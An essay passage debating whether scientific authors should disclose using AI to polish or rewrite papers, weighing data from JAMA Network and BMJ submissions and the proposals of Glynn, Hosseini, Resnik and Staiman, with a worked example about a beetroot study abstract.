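Two sets of experiments from 2025, both cited by He and Bu, suggest that the fear of disclosing AI use is reasonable. Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, and Reif, Larrick and Soll found that people judged AI users more harshly. These experiments were about work in general, so they are only indirect evidence of how editors and reviewers react to a declaration.

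The JAMA Network's figures are more relevant but harder to interpret. Declarations of AI use were more common among manuscripts that the journals rejected or the authors withdrew before review than among those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. This could mean that editors penalize disclosure, but AACR's editors also rejected manuscripts with detected AI text more often, and most of those authors had apparently declared nothing. Weaker manuscripts may involve more AI use, or editors may dislike the style of AI text whether or not authors declare it.

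Authors who want to comply may not know which uses of AI they must disclose. Many journals exempt grammar checks but not editing, and Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, lists this unclear line among the barriers to disclosure. Matsubara adds that authors may worry about *not* using AI, because a journal could ask why they submitted important data in awkward English. The JAMA Network researchers also suggest, in a reply to a reader's letter titled *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, that authors disagree about which uses they should disclose.

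Alex Glynn, who compiled the collection of papers with leftover chatbot phrases, is less sympathetic to the authors' hesitation that He and Bu had described as a "cautious approach". Glynn told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, "I would describe it as a lie", and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. That is fair to an author who reads a clear question and answers it falsely, but harsh on one who had a chatbot fix some prepositions and thought the journal's exemption for grammar checks covered it.

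### For declaring all rewriting

Glynn wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because it has no clear boundary. This is probably the best argument for making authors declare every use. Under that rule, the physiologist only has to remember that she used a chatbot, rather than work out whether her beetroot abstract has changed "substantively".

*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* gives four reasons for disclosure: fair credit, better evaluation of the research, accountability when something goes wrong, and trust. It mainly covers AI systems that carry out research, and all four reasons are stronger for those systems than for polishing text.

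Disclosure matters for accountability even when a model only reworded the abstract. A reader might notice that the published beetroot abstract uses "lowers" while the paper reports only an association. If the acknowledgments name the model and what it did, the editor has a likely explanation and knows to ask for the earlier draft. If several authors who used the same model report the same kind of error, the publisher can check other abstracts that declared using that model.

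Researchers could also learn the purpose of the rewriting from declarations, which they can't do from word counts. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, an earlier conference abstract on the BMJ data, 1,248 of the 1,431 declarations mentioned improving the writing and 107 mentioned translation.

But such a record is useful only if the authors who declare AI use are typical of those who use it, and they may not be. Authors in Europe had about 28% higher odds than those in Asia of declaring AI use to BMJ's journals. Yet in word counts, papers from China and South Korea showed far more signs of AI than papers from the UK.

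### For exempting polishing

Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues used to support mandatory disclosure, but in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (2025) they argue that authors should decide for themselves whether to declare help with grammar, style and readability. They don't extend this to text that a model writes from scratch.

Opponents of mandatory disclosure argue that polishing with a language model is becoming too ordinary to need credit. Researchers don't credit their word processors, and many never name the colleague or copy editor who corrected their English. Readers also can't tell which sentences to check from a typical statement, such as "ChatGPT was used to improve the readability of the text". Identifying those sentences would take a lot of work, and authors could hardly keep track of every change.

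A general declaration that AI polished an abstract becomes even less useful as polishing spreads. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of polished abstracts misstate a finding, compared with 5% of the rest. If authors polish one abstract in ten, a reader should put the risk for any given abstract at 5.5%, and a declaration raises that estimate to 10%. If authors polish nine in ten, the estimate starts at 9.5%, so a declaration hardly changes it. The effect of a declaration shrinks in the same way for any two different error rates. A specific statement, such as "the model drafted the last sentence", stays useful however common AI becomes.

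Hosseini and colleagues also worry that declaring language help may bias reviewers by suggesting that the authors write in a second language. Studies have found prejudice against such authors. In the JAMA Network's figures, corresponding authors from countries where English isn't an official language were more likely to declare AI use, so any penalty for declaring it would fall mostly on the researchers who benefit most from polishing. Hosseini and colleagues propose an optional checkbox that becomes visible only after publication.

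Their argument about enforcement is less convincing. They say a mandate is superfluous because journals can't reliably detect AI text. But journals can't reliably detect undeclared conflicts of interest either, and they still ask authors to declare them. Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA Network study, told MedPage Today that journals have to trust authors to be honest about AI, as they do with other disclosures.

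The weakest point in Hosseini and colleagues' argument is the claim that a model delivers what users request, so an author who asks for better grammar gets only that. The essay experiment by Uluslu and colleagues showed that a grammar request can change much more than the grammar, and models often alter how certain a claim sounds. Hosseini and colleagues do say in a note that errors can occur and that authors must check the text. But an exemption based on what the author asked for would still cover some rewrites that changed the study's claims.

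A declaration wouldn't repair those claims, though. The author has to compare the two versions whether or not the journal wants a statement.

### Where to draw the line

In *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, Resnik and Hosseini (2025) divide AI use into cases where disclosure should be mandatory, optional or unnecessary. They say it should be mandatory when the use is both intentional and substantial. They don't count editing existing text for grammar, spelling or organisation as substantial, so disclosing it is optional. An autocomplete suggestion that the author barely noticed presumably needs no disclosure.

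The later paper by Hosseini and colleagues builds on this division, and Glynn's objection to exempting light editing applies directly to it. Staiman would exempt much more, proposing in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) that authors tick boxes for the tasks they used AI for, with closer scrutiny of data analysis and code. Authors wouldn't have to declare using AI for writing, editing or translation, even when a model drafted the text, but would have to take full responsibility for the paper.

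Here is roughly how the proposals would treat the three versions of the beetroot abstract:

| Proposal | Corrected grammar | Full paraphrase | Added beginning and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glynn | Declare | Declare | Declare |
| Resnik and Hosseini | Optional | Optional if it counts as editing | Probably mandatory |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Voluntary | Voluntary if it only improves style | Not covered by the exemption |
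| Staiman | No declaration | No declaration | None for the prose; optional for the interpretation |

Staiman defends the exemption by saying that help with writing doesn't affect data or methods. That is true, but an abstract can misreport a study whose data and methods are sound. The added call for trials in people with hypertension is a scientific judgement, and readers have good reason to want to know if a model supplied it. Resnik and Hosseini's division works better for this case. It helps less with the paraphrase, because "substantial" is about as vague as the publishers' "substantive" and "extensive".

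A sensible rule would exempt corrections that leave the author's sentences recognisable and require a declaration when a model rewrites whole sentences or adds content. The author should judge which applies by comparing the finished abstract with her draft. Some cases would remain unclear, but an unnecessary declaration does little harm if editors don't punish it.

*The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), an interview study with journal editors, advises authors to disclose AI use when in doubt. It also urges journals to be more open about their non-punitive stance, so that authors feel safe doing so.

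Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) announced in November, in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*, that the medical journals *JCI* and *JCI Insight* now require an AI disclosure statement in every published paper. They also said there should be no "penalty" for using AI. When every paper has a statement, having one no longer singles out an author, although its content still can.

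According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026), a group that includes the creators of existing disclosure frameworks has begun a global consultation, with support from COPE, the STM Association and others. The consultation may lead to a common standard.
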